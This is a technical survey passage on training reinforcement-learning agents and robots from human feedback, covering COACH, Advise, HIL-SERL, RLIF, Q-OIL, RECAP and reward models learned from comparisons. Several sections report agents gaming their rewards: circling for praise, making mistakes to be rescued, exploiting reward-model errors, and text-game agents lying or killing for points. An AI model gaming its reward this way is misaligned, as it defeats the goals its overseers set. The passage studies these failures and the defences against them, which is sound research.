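The middle action first receives praise and later criticism, and praise for the best action fades as the agent adopts it. The dog experiment supports the general idea better than the exact formula. When a dog repeats its usual detour, that action has an advantage of zero, yet the group rating this dog gave the harshest average rating.

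COACH, the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea, uses each piece of feedback f to adjust the policy's parameters θ:

Δθ = α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

The gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction that most increases the probability of the action, and α is the learning rate. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for common actions receiving feedback more often. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, these updates increase the expected return until the policy reaches a local optimum. COACH keeps no record of past judgements that could contradict new ones.

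One of the researchers used COACH to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER, which predicts how much approval an action will get, sometimes lost behaviours it had learned. In one test, the trainer praised the robot many times in quick succession for staying still near a ball. When the trainer later praised it once for the same thing, it drove off. The single praise was smaller than TAMER had predicted, so the estimate for staying fell below the estimate for driving forward. In COACH, any praise makes the action more likely.

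COACH uses no environment reward, so nothing corrects a trainer who has the wrong goal in mind. MacGlashan and colleagues expected adding reward to be straightforward, but they did not try it.

### How far the guarantee goes

Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can settle on a poor policy when people give other kinds of feedback, because it ignores the discount factor γ. In their example, one route gives a reward of 4 and then 10, while the other gives 10 immediately. The second is better if γ is below 0.6, but COACH chooses the first because its undiscounted total is higher.

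Their corrected version, E-COACH, multiplies the feedback at step t by γ^t. They prove that it also works with a trainer who gives 1 for every correct action and 0 for every other. But the proof sums 1 + γ + γ² + … over infinitely many steps, so it doesn't cover a task that ends at a goal. In the six-square game, an agent at C would collect 1 for finishing, or 0.9/(1 − 0.81) = 4.74 for stepping back and forth between B and C. E-COACH would therefore give the agent the same incentive to circle for praise as adding feedback to its reward does.

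Neural networks create another difficulty because they usually need to see each example many times. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) introduced Deep COACH, a version of COACH that learned from raw pixels in Minecraft. Two of the researchers trained agents to walk to a gold block or patrol the edge of a room in 10 to 15 minutes, with fewer than 100 pieces of feedback. The network had already learned from 10,000 examples how to compress images, so the feedback only had to train two small layers.

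Deep COACH stores each piece of feedback with up to ten of the steps before it, and replays these records during training. It multiplies each step's contribution by the action's current probability divided by its probability when the agent took it. This corrects for changes in how often the agent chooses the action, but the stored feedback is still relative to the agent's old behaviour, so replay brings back part of the problem that COACH was designed to avoid. The store had no size limit, so old praise never dropped out. In the example above, the agent would keep replaying praise for the middle action after that action's advantage had fallen to −0.35.

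### Does the rat learn to pull the chain?

Outdated praise also causes the problem in the NeurIPS reviewer's example, in which a trainer rewards a rat for approaching a chain, then for touching it, and finally for pulling it. Griffith and colleagues replied that environment reward would produce the right behaviour once the praise stopped.

The reply is convincing for the first step, since the rat has to approach the chain before pulling it and praise for approaching stays correct. Beside the chain, however, touching and pulling compete. If the trainer has praised touching five times and then pulling twice, the weights are 4⁵ = 1,024 and 4² = 16, assuming one best action per state and a consistency of 0.8. An agent choosing between the two by labels alone would pull less than 2% of the time. It would rarely discover the reward for pulling, and the trainer would have few chances to praise pulling.

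As with a mistaken label, Bayesian Q-learning could eventually outweigh the old praise, but that could take a long time.

The reply works much better for the version of Advise that allows several good actions. The same labels then give touching a probability of 0.999 and pulling 0.94, so a modest difference in reward can determine which one the agent chooses. DPS uses this version and also gradually reduces the labels' influence. The reply fails if there is no environment reward, and the agent would then need a method like COACH, in which praise eventually stops having an effect.

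### Written advice

A label records whether an action was good but not why, which makes it hard to apply to new situations. Tasrin, Al Nahian and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Reinforcement Learning through Natural Language Guidance*, replaced labels with sentences. Online workers had explained why particular moves made sense in Frogger, and the researchers used 1,741 of these examples for training. One network learned to generate advice for any picture of the game, much as other software captions photographs. A second network took the advice and the picture as input and scored each action.

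A third network learned from environment reward. The agent chose actions from a weighted sum of the two sets of scores. The weight on advice fell in steps, reaching zero after about 6,000 of the 10,500 episodes. When the game gave frequent rewards, the agent with advice quickly learned a decent policy, while an agent without advice struggled for the first 3,000 episodes and took much longer to catch up. When the game gave a reward only for reaching the goal and a penalty only for dying, the agent without advice learned to stand still, because that was safer than risking the penalty.

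The experiment doesn't show that the words themselves helped. Each explanation came with the move it explained, so a network could have learned to copy the moves. The advice network also generated its sentences from the same picture that the scoring network received. A fair test would compare this system with one trained on the same pictures and moves without the sentences.

### Judging actions as the agent takes them

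In all the systems so far in this section that combine feedback with reward, the feedback's influence fades. A designer may want that influence to last because the reward leaves something out. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, studied text adventure games in which the agent earns points for achieving its goals, sometimes by lying or killing. They trained classifiers to recognise harmful actions, using people's annotations of such harms in the games' scenes.

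They left the reward-trained agent unchanged and blended its action probabilities with the classifiers' each time it acted:

π(a) = (1 − α) P_RL(a) + α P_attribute(a)

The table gives results for ten test games. Points are a percentage of those available, and the other measures are scaled so that an agent acting at random scores 100.

| Agent | Points | Ethical violations | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
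| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward only | 29.7 | 162 | 164 |
| Blend, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 96 |
| Classifier only, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 88 |
| Penalty during training | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |

The blend reduced harm but lost about half the points. The last row shows an earlier agent by Pan and colleagues, which lowers the Q-values of harmful actions during training. It kept nearly all its points and committed only slightly more violations than the blend, so it offers a better trade-off on these totals. But each blended agent targeted one kind of harm, and the totals average over all of them. The classifiers could reduce the targeted harm much further. Killing fell to 50 with the classifier alone, compared with 102 for the agent trained with a penalty.

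Part of the lost score comes from adding the agent's and the classifier's probabilities. Mujtaba and colleagues credit this rule to Griffith and colleagues, who multiplied the probabilities instead. If the reward-trained agent prefers one of two harmless actions by 0.9 to 0.1, and the classifier gives both 0.5 because it detects no harm in either, adding with equal weights reduces the preference to 0.7 to 0.3, while multiplying leaves it unchanged. If the first action is harmful and the classifier gives it only 0.05, adding still leaves it a probability of 0.48, while multiplying reduces it to 0.32.

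Blending when the agent acts avoids retraining, but it can be used to increase violations as well as reduce them. It made the agent trained with a penalty commit more violations, in some cases nearly as many as the agent trained on reward alone.

Language models can use a multiplying rule too. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes Q♯, which learns Q-values from reward and adds them to a fixed language model's scores for each possible next word. The model exponentiates its scores to get probabilities, so adding a Q-value to a word's score multiplies that word's probability.

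A simpler approach is to let a second language model choose the agent's commands. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had one model propose four or eight commands at each turn of a computer task and another pick the one to run. With four proposals, the success rate rose from 73.3% to 77.9% for the larger of two proposing models and from 47.5% to 52.8% for the smaller. With eight, the rates were 76.7% and 55.2%, respectively. The agents took 40 to 50% fewer turns but produced about four to nine times as much text in total.

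Bhandari and colleagues prove that such selection does no harm if the chosen actions have an average advantage of at least zero. Advantage is defined as in COACH, relative to the proposing model's usual behaviour, and averaged over the situations the combined agent reaches. The judge can therefore make mistakes in some situations if its better choices in others offset them. In these tests, though, both judges were stronger than the models they guided. One of them, Kimi-K3, solves about 88% of the tasks by itself, so it would have worked better alone than as a judge.

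A judge that only selects among proposed actions can't help when all of them are bad. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) trains a critic that predicts what may follow from an action, then writes an assessment of how good the action is and why. The agent can use the explanation to revise the action, instead of relying on random exploration to find a better one.

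## Human corrections during robot learning with a task reward

A person standing next to a robot can correct its actions as well as judge them. Many researchers who train physical robots now let the person take over the controls, move the robot out of trouble and then hand control back. The robot also receives a reward when it completes the task, so it can learn from both the corrections and the reward.

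### What a takeover adds to a label

When a person takes over from the robot, the timing suggests that the robot was doing badly, as a "wrong" label would. The person's movements also show an alternative. This matters for a robot arm that can move in any direction, because a "wrong" label rules out only one of infinitely many movements. Action advice also provides an alternative, but in a takeover the person carries it out, often for many steps in a row.

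A takeover also changes what happens next, whereas a "wrong" label leaves the robot in the situation its mistake led to. The person can bring the robot to places it would not have found alone, and the task reward then provides evidence about whether the person's actions worked.

A takeover is harder to interpret in other ways. The person doesn't indicate which earlier step was the mistake, and the correction may be clumsy or just a different way of doing the task.

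### HIL-SERL

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Robotics* in 2025) describes a system called HIL-SERL. The operator first creates the reward by steering the arm with a 3D mouse for about five minutes to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. A classifier trained on these examples then gives a reward of 1 when the camera images appear to show a completed task and 0 otherwise. Its accuracy is usually above 95%. The reward therefore comes from human judgement too, but it is fixed before the robot starts practising.

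The operator next records 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into the demo buffer. When the robot practises, its own steps go into a separate RL buffer. Steps from takeovers go into both.

The robot draws half of each training batch from the demo buffer and half from the RL buffer, so it replays each human step more often than each of its own. Suppose the demo buffer holds 4,000 steps and the RL buffer holds 20,000. The robot replays each of its own steps at a rate proportional to 1/20,000. A takeover step is in both buffers, so its rate is proportional to 1/4,000 + 1/20,000, which is six times as high. If the robot practises for another 20,000 steps without a takeover, the ratio rises to eleven.

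This extra weight would be risky if the robot simply copied the person. HIL-SERL instead uses the steps to learn Q-values with an off-policy algorithm, and adjusts the policy towards actions with high Q-values. A clumsy correction that delays success should end up with a low Q-value, however often the robot replays it. Like action biasing, corrections let the person influence what the robot experiences without changing the reward.

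HIL-SERL has no schedule for fading out human influence on the robot. Operators took over often at first and less as the robot improved, and the takeover rate fell to zero by the end of training. The researchers advise against repeatedly using long takeovers that lead the robot to success, because this inflates the robot's value estimates and can make learning unstable.

The table compares HIL-SERL with HG-DAgger, which learns by imitating the person's corrections. Both methods had the same number of practice episodes and roughly the same number of takeovers. The success rates come from 100 trials per task.

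| Task | Training (hours) | Success, imitation | Success, HIL-SERL | Seconds per attempt, imitation | Seconds per attempt, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Clip a cable in place | 1.25 | 95% | 100% | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Fit the top of a shelf | 1 | 35% | 100% | 8.9 | 2.4 |
| Assemble a car dashboard | 2 | 41% | 100% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
| Pass an object between arms | 2.5 | 79% | 100% | 16.1 | 13.6 |
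| Fit a timing belt | 6 | 2% | 100% | 9.1 | 7.2 |

Over the ten individual tasks with takeovers, imitation succeeded 54% of the time on average, while HIL-SERL never failed. A robot with a true success rate of 97% would have about a 5% chance of completing 100 trials without a failure. HIL-SERL was also faster because discounting makes an early success worth more than a late one, whereas imitation doesn't reward finishing sooner than the person did.

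The takeovers seem to explain most of HIL-SERL's lead over other reinforcement learning methods. When Luo and colleagues removed them and supplied 200 demonstrations instead, success fell to 48% on the memory card and 0% on the dashboard. IBRL, which combines an imitation policy with a learned one, reached 75% and 0% on the same tasks with as many demonstrations.

The robot learned each task from scratch, and the researchers did not test it in unstructured surroundings.

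### Using the takeover as the reward

Some of the same researchers had earlier tried to do without a task reward in *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023). They gave the robot a reward of −1 for the step just before a takeover and 0 for every other step. In their example, a safety driver brakes hard just before a collision. A car that imitated the driver would learn to brake hard, while a car that tried to avoid takeovers would learn to stay out of such situations.

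This can produce a robot that is better than the person, provided that the person judges better than they act. Suppose the person judges the robot by the standard of some good policy, and steps in whenever the robot's action is worse than that policy's by more than δ. A robot that avoids these takeovers loses at most δ whenever it departs from the standard. If it departs in a fraction ε of the states it visits, then

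V(robot) ≥ V(standard) − δε/(1 − γ)

where V is the expected return. The corresponding guarantee for imitation has the value of the person's own control in place of V(standard). The robot is therefore sure to surpass the person if the standard is better than the person's own control by more than δε/(1 − γ).

For example, suppose the standard is worth 9 and the person's own control is worth 6. With δ = 0.1, ε = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, the last term is 0.2, so the robot is guaranteed at least 8.8, while an imitator is guaranteed only 5.8. The published theorem also assumes that the person would never interrupt their own way of acting. This assumption would rule out such a large gap between the person's judgement and skill, but the argument above doesn't need it.

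The simulated people in the experiments followed a weaker rule. They used a separate value function to compare the robot's action with their own, and usually stepped in if their own was clearly better. They would rarely have interrupted a robot that copied them exactly, so the robot did not have to surpass them to avoid takeovers.

With RLIF, the robot often outperformed the person correcting it. In a simulated walking task, a person who could reach only about 20% of the reference score trained a robot that scored 103%. HG-DAgger reached 12%, and RLIF with takeovers at random moments reached 19%. Good judgement about when to take over was crucial, as RLIF's score fell to 34% when the value function used for that judgement came from the data of a 10% expert. But the robot also started with ten recordings of an expert walking, so it had seen better examples than this person could provide.

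With a real operator, a robot arm learned to insert a peg in 20 minutes and then succeeded in all 20 trials. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with a success rate of 95%.

RLIF has no task reward to compensate for a trainer who intervenes at the wrong times. It also relies on the trainer to interrupt an agent that stops making progress. In the six-square game, an agent that moved back and forth between B and C without being interrupted would earn 0, the same as an agent that finished.

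### When people step in

RLIF's model assumes that people react to a bad action. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight people experienced in controlling robots remotely, who supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks with HIL-SERL. The researchers judged each action with a value function from a fully trained policy.

The robot's actions just before takeovers were hardly worse than its other actions. People tended to take over after progress had stalled for several steps. A model based on stalled progress predicted 61% of the takeovers in data it had not seen, but only 17.5% of its predictions were correct. A model based on bad actions did worse, at 45% and 11%. Random predictions were correct 8% of the time. RLIF therefore often penalizes a step that was no worse than the others.

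The corrections were also poor. After a typical correcting action, the robot needed about three times as many steps to finish as after the best action. After a typical demonstration action, it needed about twice as many. In 30% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from success than when the person took control. Depending on the participant, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. These figures may slightly understate the quality of the corrections, because the value function came from a policy with its own way of doing the task and may undervalue other good ways.

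The study also provides more evidence that the choice of simulated trainer can determine which algorithm looks best. HIL-SERL did better with takeovers at random moments than with a simulated trainer that reacted to bad actions, while the latter favoured HG-DAgger. Six algorithms ranked in the same order with simulated trainers that reacted to stalled progress as with four real people.

### A bonus for following the person

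The researchers concluded that a robot should treat corrections as suggestions about where to explore. Their algorithm, Q-OIL, gives a small bonus b to every takeover step. If this bonus were added to the reward in the ordinary way, an agent could learn to make mistakes so that the trainer would rescue it. Suppose an agent in the six-square game steps back from C to B, and the trainer always takes over at B and moves it to C, for a bonus of 0.25. Repeating this forever makes stepping back from C worth 0.9 × 0.25/(1 − 0.81) = 1.18, while finishing is worth 1.

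Q-OIL avoids this with two sets of Q-values. The first uses the task reward alone. The second adds the bonus for the current step but takes the value of the next state from the first set:

Q_opt(s, a) = r + b + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

The policy follows Q_opt. In the example, moving from B to C is now worth 0.25 + 0.9 = 1.15, but stepping back from C is worth only 0.81, so the agent finishes. In Knox and colleagues' terms, using a single set of Q-values would be reward shaping, and using two sets amounts to action biasing.

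As takeovers become rarer, the robot replays fewer steps that carry a bonus, so the bonus fades without a schedule. But Q-OIL also trains the policy with a small term for imitating the corrections, and the weight of that term stays fixed.

On three tasks with a real robot arm, Q-OIL's success rate was 10 to 50 percentage points higher than the other methods', and it needed almost 30% less human effort. One person supervised all this training. Training lasted at most 10,000 steps, and HIL-SERL learned little in that time. The result therefore shows that Q-OIL learns faster, but it doesn't contradict HIL-SERL's perfect scores after longer training.

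The researchers also used Q-OIL to improve a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. They built on *EXPO-FT* (2026), in which an operator can replace individual steps of a planned sequence. With Q-OIL, the robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a bag in 15 of 30 attempts, while the same system without the bonus never succeeded. The robot succeeded at pouring coffee beans in 70% of attempts with Q-OIL and 30% without the bonus, but each rate comes from only ten attempts.

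### Marking every correction as good

The company Physical Intelligence trains a whole vision-language-action model on practice and human corrections. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, RECAP, in which people label each attempt as a success or failure. The robot loses one point per step and a large amount for failing, so a second network can learn to predict how many steps remain until success.

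Comparing the network's predictions before and after a stretch of behaviour shows whether that behaviour helped. Suppose the network predicts 100 more steps, and after 50 steps it predicts another 30. The robot has saved 20 steps, so its advantage is +20. RECAP marks each action as "positive" or "negative" depending on whether its advantage exceeds a threshold, then trains the model to reproduce all the actions together with their marks. When the robot works, RECAP prompts the model for "positive" actions, so the model can learn from bad attempts without copying them.

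RECAP makes an exception for corrections and marks every one "positive". If a person takes 50 steps and leaves the robot with 70 to go, the advantage is −20, but the model still learns the correction as a good action. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable if experts always correct well, but acknowledge that even experts cannot guarantee consistent corrections. They expect corrections mainly to fix large mistakes, while practice improves details such as speed.

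RECAP more than doubled the number of successes per hour for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. It is unclear how much the corrections contributed, because the main experiments did not train any one task both with and without them. In box assembly, the robot became twice as productive after two rounds, each with 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections. But it became 50% more productive at folding T-shirts and shorts without any corrections. In a stricter folding test, the robot learned without corrections to keep the collar facing up, and succeeded 97% of the time.

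### Telling the robot which way to change

A person can also correct a robot without taking control. In *CueLearner*, the trainer gives relative feedback, such as "more to the left". Such feedback contains more information than "wrong" but doesn't require the trainer to know the exact action. A network learns to predict the correction for any state and action, and the robot applies the predicted corrections repeatedly. In the navigation test, where each correction was about 20°, a robot heading 50° too far to the right would turn left by about 20° at a time until the predicted correction was close to zero.

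While the robot learns from reward, the network guides every second episode and stops after a set number of episodes. The guidance doesn't change the reward. In simulated billiards, 500 to 1,000 pieces of relative feedback cut training time by about a third, and matching this took five times as many right-or-wrong labels. For a four-legged robot rewarded only for reaching its goal, 350 to 500 pieces of relative feedback were enough, whereas nearly ten times as many right-or-wrong labels were needed. Demonstrations were more efficient for this robot, since 50 to 100 were enough.

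Programs generated the feedback in these comparisons, but in the final experiment the researchers gave it themselves, choosing between "already optimal", "clockwise" and "counterclockwise". They collected 500 answers in under 40 minutes, and the resulting policy guided a real robot through obstacle courses.

The same network can adjust a finished policy. When the researchers rotated the robot's distance sensor by 15°, its success rate fell from 93% to 72%, and 500 pieces of feedback raised it to 82%. The method failed in a very different building, where the robot needed larger changes. Its success rate fell from 68% to 65% with corrections limited to 60°, and to 61% without that limit.

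*BEE* (2026) also trains a separate correction model, but from takeovers. It had the highest success rate on each of its four tasks and needed the fewest takeovers on the three that used a real robot.

### People of unknown reliability

HIL-SERL, RLIF, Q-OIL, RECAP and CueLearner do not estimate how reliable the person is. The effect of bad feedback depends on what the task reward can correct. In HIL-SERL, bad corrections mostly waste time, because the reward determines the Q-values. In RLIF, badly timed takeovers change the goal. RECAP trains the model to treat even bad corrections as good actions, and *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which adapts RECAP for a humanoid robot in shops, does the same. In CueLearner, the robot can recover from bad guidance while it learns from reward, but not when CueLearner's network adjusts a finished policy.

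Q-OIL gives everyone's corrections the same bonus, even though the participants in its study differed greatly in how reliable their corrections were. If we take a participant's consistency to be the share of their corrections that improved on the robot's action, Advise would multiply the odds in favour of a correction by 1.07 for the least reliable participant and 2.3 for the most reliable.

Some recent systems allow for poor corrections. *ROVE* (2026) addresses humanoid robots, which are so hard to control remotely that takeovers are often hesitant or wrong. It learns a value function from data of mixed quality instead of treating every correction as expert behaviour. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) comes closest to modelling reliability. How much it constrains the robot's policy in each state depends on how uncertain the human interventions are there.

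However, uncertainty doesn't reliably indicate error, because a person who makes the same mistake every time may look certain. Advise has a similar problem, since it treats ten identical wrong labels as strong evidence. Teegavarapu and colleagues could identify bad corrections because they had a value function from a fully trained policy, which a robot doesn't have while it is still learning the task.

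## Learning a reward model from human comparisons instead

HIL-SERL's operators supplied the robot's reward by training a classifier on images of success and failure. That works when one image shows whether the robot has finished the task, but to judge a backflip, people have to see the whole movement. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents entirely on people's choices between short video clips. They treated these choices as evidence about what the reward should be, whereas Advise treats a judgement as evidence about which action best earns a reward that already exists.

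### From choices to rewards

The person watches two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long. They pick the better one, call it a tie, or say that they can't tell. A neural network, the reward model, predicts a reward for every step, and R₁ and R₂ are the sums of its predictions over the two clips. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns these sums into the probability that the person prefers the first clip:

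P(clip 1 preferred) = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

The predicted probability that a person prefers the segment with the higher summed reward depends only on the difference between the two sums. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 1.39 gives 80% and 3 gives 95%. In chess, the difference between two players' ratings similarly predicts how often one will beat the other.

Training adjusts the network to make people's choices as probable as possible. Suppose a new reward model for the six-square game predicts 0 for every move, and a person prefers a clip of the agent moving from B to C over a clip of it falling from B into the pit. The model assigns this choice a probability of 50%, so the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69. If training makes the predicted reward for the preferred move 1.39 higher than for the other, the loss falls to 0.22.

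People sometimes press the wrong key no matter how obvious the answer is, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of choices were random. This changes the predicted probability from P to 0.9P + 0.05, which equals 0.95P + 0.05(1 − P). Deep Policy Shaping uses the same formula for labels, where the 10% assumption corresponds to a consistency of 0.95.

While the agent trains to maximise the predicted reward, a program picks pairs of clips of the agent's recent behaviour and sends them to the person. The reward model refits to all the person's recent choices. The program favoured pairs for which several copies of the reward model gave different predictions, though in some tasks picking pairs at random worked better.

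To withhold the environment reward, the researchers blacked out the score on the screen. They also hid the ends of episodes, because a game that stops when the character dies reveals that dying matters.

### Results with a hidden reward

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the real reward. Agents trained on 1,400 comparisons from an oracle did slightly better than those trained on the real reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model had learned to reward behaviour that usually comes before success, so agents were rewarded sooner.

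Seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons for each. Agents trained on an oracle's comparisons did as well, or nearly as well, as agents trained on the real score in BeamRider and Pong, but never did in Space Invaders or Breakout. Human comparisons often worked about as well as 40% fewer comparisons from the oracle. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, human comparisons worked better than the real score because people favoured any progress towards overtaking. Each result with human feedback comes from a single run, so differences between games may partly be luck.

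The researchers designed the method to teach behaviour that has no ready-made reward. In less than an hour, they used 900 comparisons to teach a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips and land upright each time. They used about 1,300 to teach an Enduro driver to keep level with other cars instead of passing them.

Researchers still train simulated robots this way. In *UBP2* (2026), a reward model fitted to comparisons is the only source of reward, and the agent learns to predict how its environment will respond so that it can plan. But the best-known use is now in language models, where people choose between two answers to the same request. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), researchers originally applied reinforcement learning to these models to make them helpful, harmless and honest. For reasoning and agents, the dominant approach is now to reward outcomes that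 a program can check, such as a correct answer or code that passes its tests.

### Two meanings of 1.39

In Advise, a "right" label from a trainer with a consistency of 0.8 adds log 4 = 1.39 to the log-odds that an action is best. In a reward model, a gap of 1.39 in predicted reward between two clips gives an 80% chance that a person will prefer the higher-scoring clip. The numbers agree because both methods use the same logistic curve, but the first measures evidence that an action is best and the second measures a difference in reward.

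Suppose people judge the move from B to C, either by labelling it or by comparing it with stepping back to A. The table shows what each method infers from different numbers of judgements.

| Judgements for and against the move | Advise: log-odds from the labels | Reward model: gap between the clips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1.39 | Grows until regularisation stops it |
| 8 and 2 | 8.32 | 1.39 |
| 80 and 20 | 83.2 | 1.39 |

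Advise becomes more certain as the majority grows, whereas the reward model treats disagreement as a sign that the two clips are close in value. Further judgements make its estimate of the gap more precise but not larger. (Allowing for 10% random choices would raise the gap to 1.61.)

The reward model learns the sizes of rewards from how inconsistently people choose between clips. If people make mistakes at the same rate in every comparison, the model will learn the same gap between a good move and a fatal one as between a good move and a slight detour. If they never make mistakes, it can't measure the gap at all. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) points out that a reward of 11 beats a reward of 10 just as surely as a reward of 100 does. The model can learn the difference between 11 and 100 only from clips whose rewards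 lie in between.

In Advise, the 1.39 makes the agent more likely to move to C whenever it is at B, but has no direct effect anywhere else. In the reward model, the 1.39 becomes a reward, and Q-learning passes 0.9 × 1.39 = 1.25 of it back to the move from A to B, so one judgement also helps the agent choose well at A.

But the agent can collect a reward repeatedly. If the model predicts 1.39 for moving from B to C and 0 for stepping back, an agent at C can earn 6.57 by going back and forth forever. It will therefore finish only if the model predicts more than 6.57 for reaching the goal. People can teach the model to predict this by preferring clips in which the agent finishes, if the program shows them such clips.

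### When people set the goal

Advise requires a designer who can already write down a reward for success. When the reward model is learned from comparisons, people's choices define success instead. Comparing behaviours also takes less expertise than shaping a policy, at least in principle. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi note that a person who shapes an agent's policy should know a nearly optimal one, whereas a person can recognise a backflip without knowing how a robot should move its joints.

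The drawback is that the agent has nothing to check people's choices against. Random errors do limited damage, because they shrink the gaps in learned reward between better and worse behavior without reversing them. Ibarz and colleagues found that human annotators chose wrongly 5 to 10% of the time, and that error rates of this size had little effect in most of their nine Atari games but did serious harm in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare.

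Feedback that consistently departed from the game's real aim did more damage. In Montezuma's Revenge, annotators marked down clips in which the character died, although the score does not penalise death, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The agent could then sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit. An agent that also learned from the score could have discovered that these habits lowered it.

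Whether such choices are mistakes depends on what the designer wants. A person who dislikes seeing the character die may prefer a cautious player, and then the score is the wrong goal. Environment reward can help correct human feedback only where it specifies the task more accurately than the feedback does.

### Searching for the reward model's mistakes

An agent that maximises predicted reward seeks out behaviour that the reward model scores too highly. Ibarz and colleagues showed this by freezing reward models from successful runs and training new agents on them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose while the real score collapsed. Christiano and colleagues saw something similar when they collected all the comparisons at the start. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it repeated the same rally endlessly.

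In both studies, continuing to ask people for comparisons helped correct the agent's exploitation of errors in the reward model. Once an agent starts to exploit an error, annotators see clips of the new behaviour and can judge them worse than other clips. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only when the reward model was frozen.

A network that predicts labels, such as the one in Deep Policy Shaping, also makes errors in unfamiliar states. But those errors only affect which action the agent chooses in those states. The agent does not add up predicted approval over time, so it has no incentive to move towards states where the network overestimates approval.

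Agents can exploit environment reward too. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe an agent in a boat-racing game that kept hitting targets along the track for points instead of finishing the race. Advise would only partly prevent this, because the agent's growing evidence that hitting targets earns points would eventually outweigh a trainer's fixed number of labels.

### Time, new situations and cost

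When trainers label a single action, they have already considered where it leads. A comparison covers a whole clip, so learning a reward model from comparisons requires inferring which moment made the difference. If a person prefers moving from A to B to C over moving from B to A to B, it takes other comparisons that share some of the same steps to identify which step mattered.

Most methods fit a reward model to human choices between whole clips, then train the agent on the model's estimates for single steps, which are unreliable. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) argue in *PAWS* that this mismatch does serious harm. Their method updates the policy from estimates for whole segments, and it outperformed earlier methods on simulated manipulation and walking tasks.

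Longer clips also give people more context. Christiano and colleagues would have needed far more comparisons to get the same results on the robot tasks if they had used single frames instead of clips. But the information in a clip grows more slowly than its length, so they used the shortest clips that people could judge without spending most of their time working out what was happening.

A reward model has an advantage if the environment changes. Suppose someone rewires the controls in the six-square game so that the command for "right" moves the agent down. An agent that follows people's earlier labels favoring "right" at A now falls into the pit. A reward model that scores where the agent ends up is still correct, so the agent can learn the new controls without asking anyone. The Atari reward models in both studies scored only what was on the screen, not the agent's commands. This advantage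 disappears if people were judging decisions instead of results, a possibility discussed below.

Comparisons are cheap to collect. Each one took contractors three to five seconds, and in 2017 about 5,000 of them cost around $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. People saw less than 1% of what the agent did, because the reward model scored the rest.

Comparisons have to supply the entire goal, while labels only supplement a reward that the environment provides without human effort. The best result on the first Wargus map came from a user who gave 33 labels, far fewer than the 700 comparisons behind the robot results, though the tasks differ too much to compare these counts fairly. Still, if a correct reward already exists, asking people to reconstruct it from comparisons wastes their time.

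The two approaches therefore suit different tasks. Advise works best when the reward is correct but rare, as in a maze, and the trainer can recognise a good move long before the reward arrives. A few labels then greatly reduce how much the agent has to explore, and the reward can later correct mistakes in the labels. A reward model is better suited to tasks where nobody can write the reward down but almost anyone can recognise a good result, and where people stay available as the agent's behaviour changes.

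### Do people compare rewards or decisions?

The Bradley–Terry formula above assumes that people compare the total reward within each clip. In the six-square game, that would make them indifferent between moving from B to C and falling from B into the pit, since both moves earn 0.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead compare regret, which measures how far each decision fell short of the best one available. The regret of a clip is

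Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)]

where V* and Q* are the values of the state and the action under the best policy, and the sum runs over the steps in the clip. At B, V* is 0.9. Moving to C has a regret of 0, and falling into the pit has a regret of 0.9. Putting this gap into the same logistic curve gives a 71% preference for moving to C.

To test the idea, the researchers taught people to play a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid and explained its rewards in dollars. They then had 50 people who understood the task make a total of 1,812 choices between clips. On held-out choices, the regret model had an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the choices people actually made. Even the regret model leaves most of the variation in people's choices unexplained.

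A separate test supports the idea. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in total reward, people still tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position relative to where it started. With roughly 20 to 90 comparisons, the regret model also produced a nearly optimal policy more often than the other model. With about 180 or more, both models always did.

The instructions probably matter too. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to choose the clip in which better things happened and to judge only what they saw in the clips. This encourages people to compare results. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either results or decisions, depending on their training and the interface. If so, a designer could ask for the kind of judgement that the learning algorithm assumes.

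### Rewards that comparisons can't tell apart

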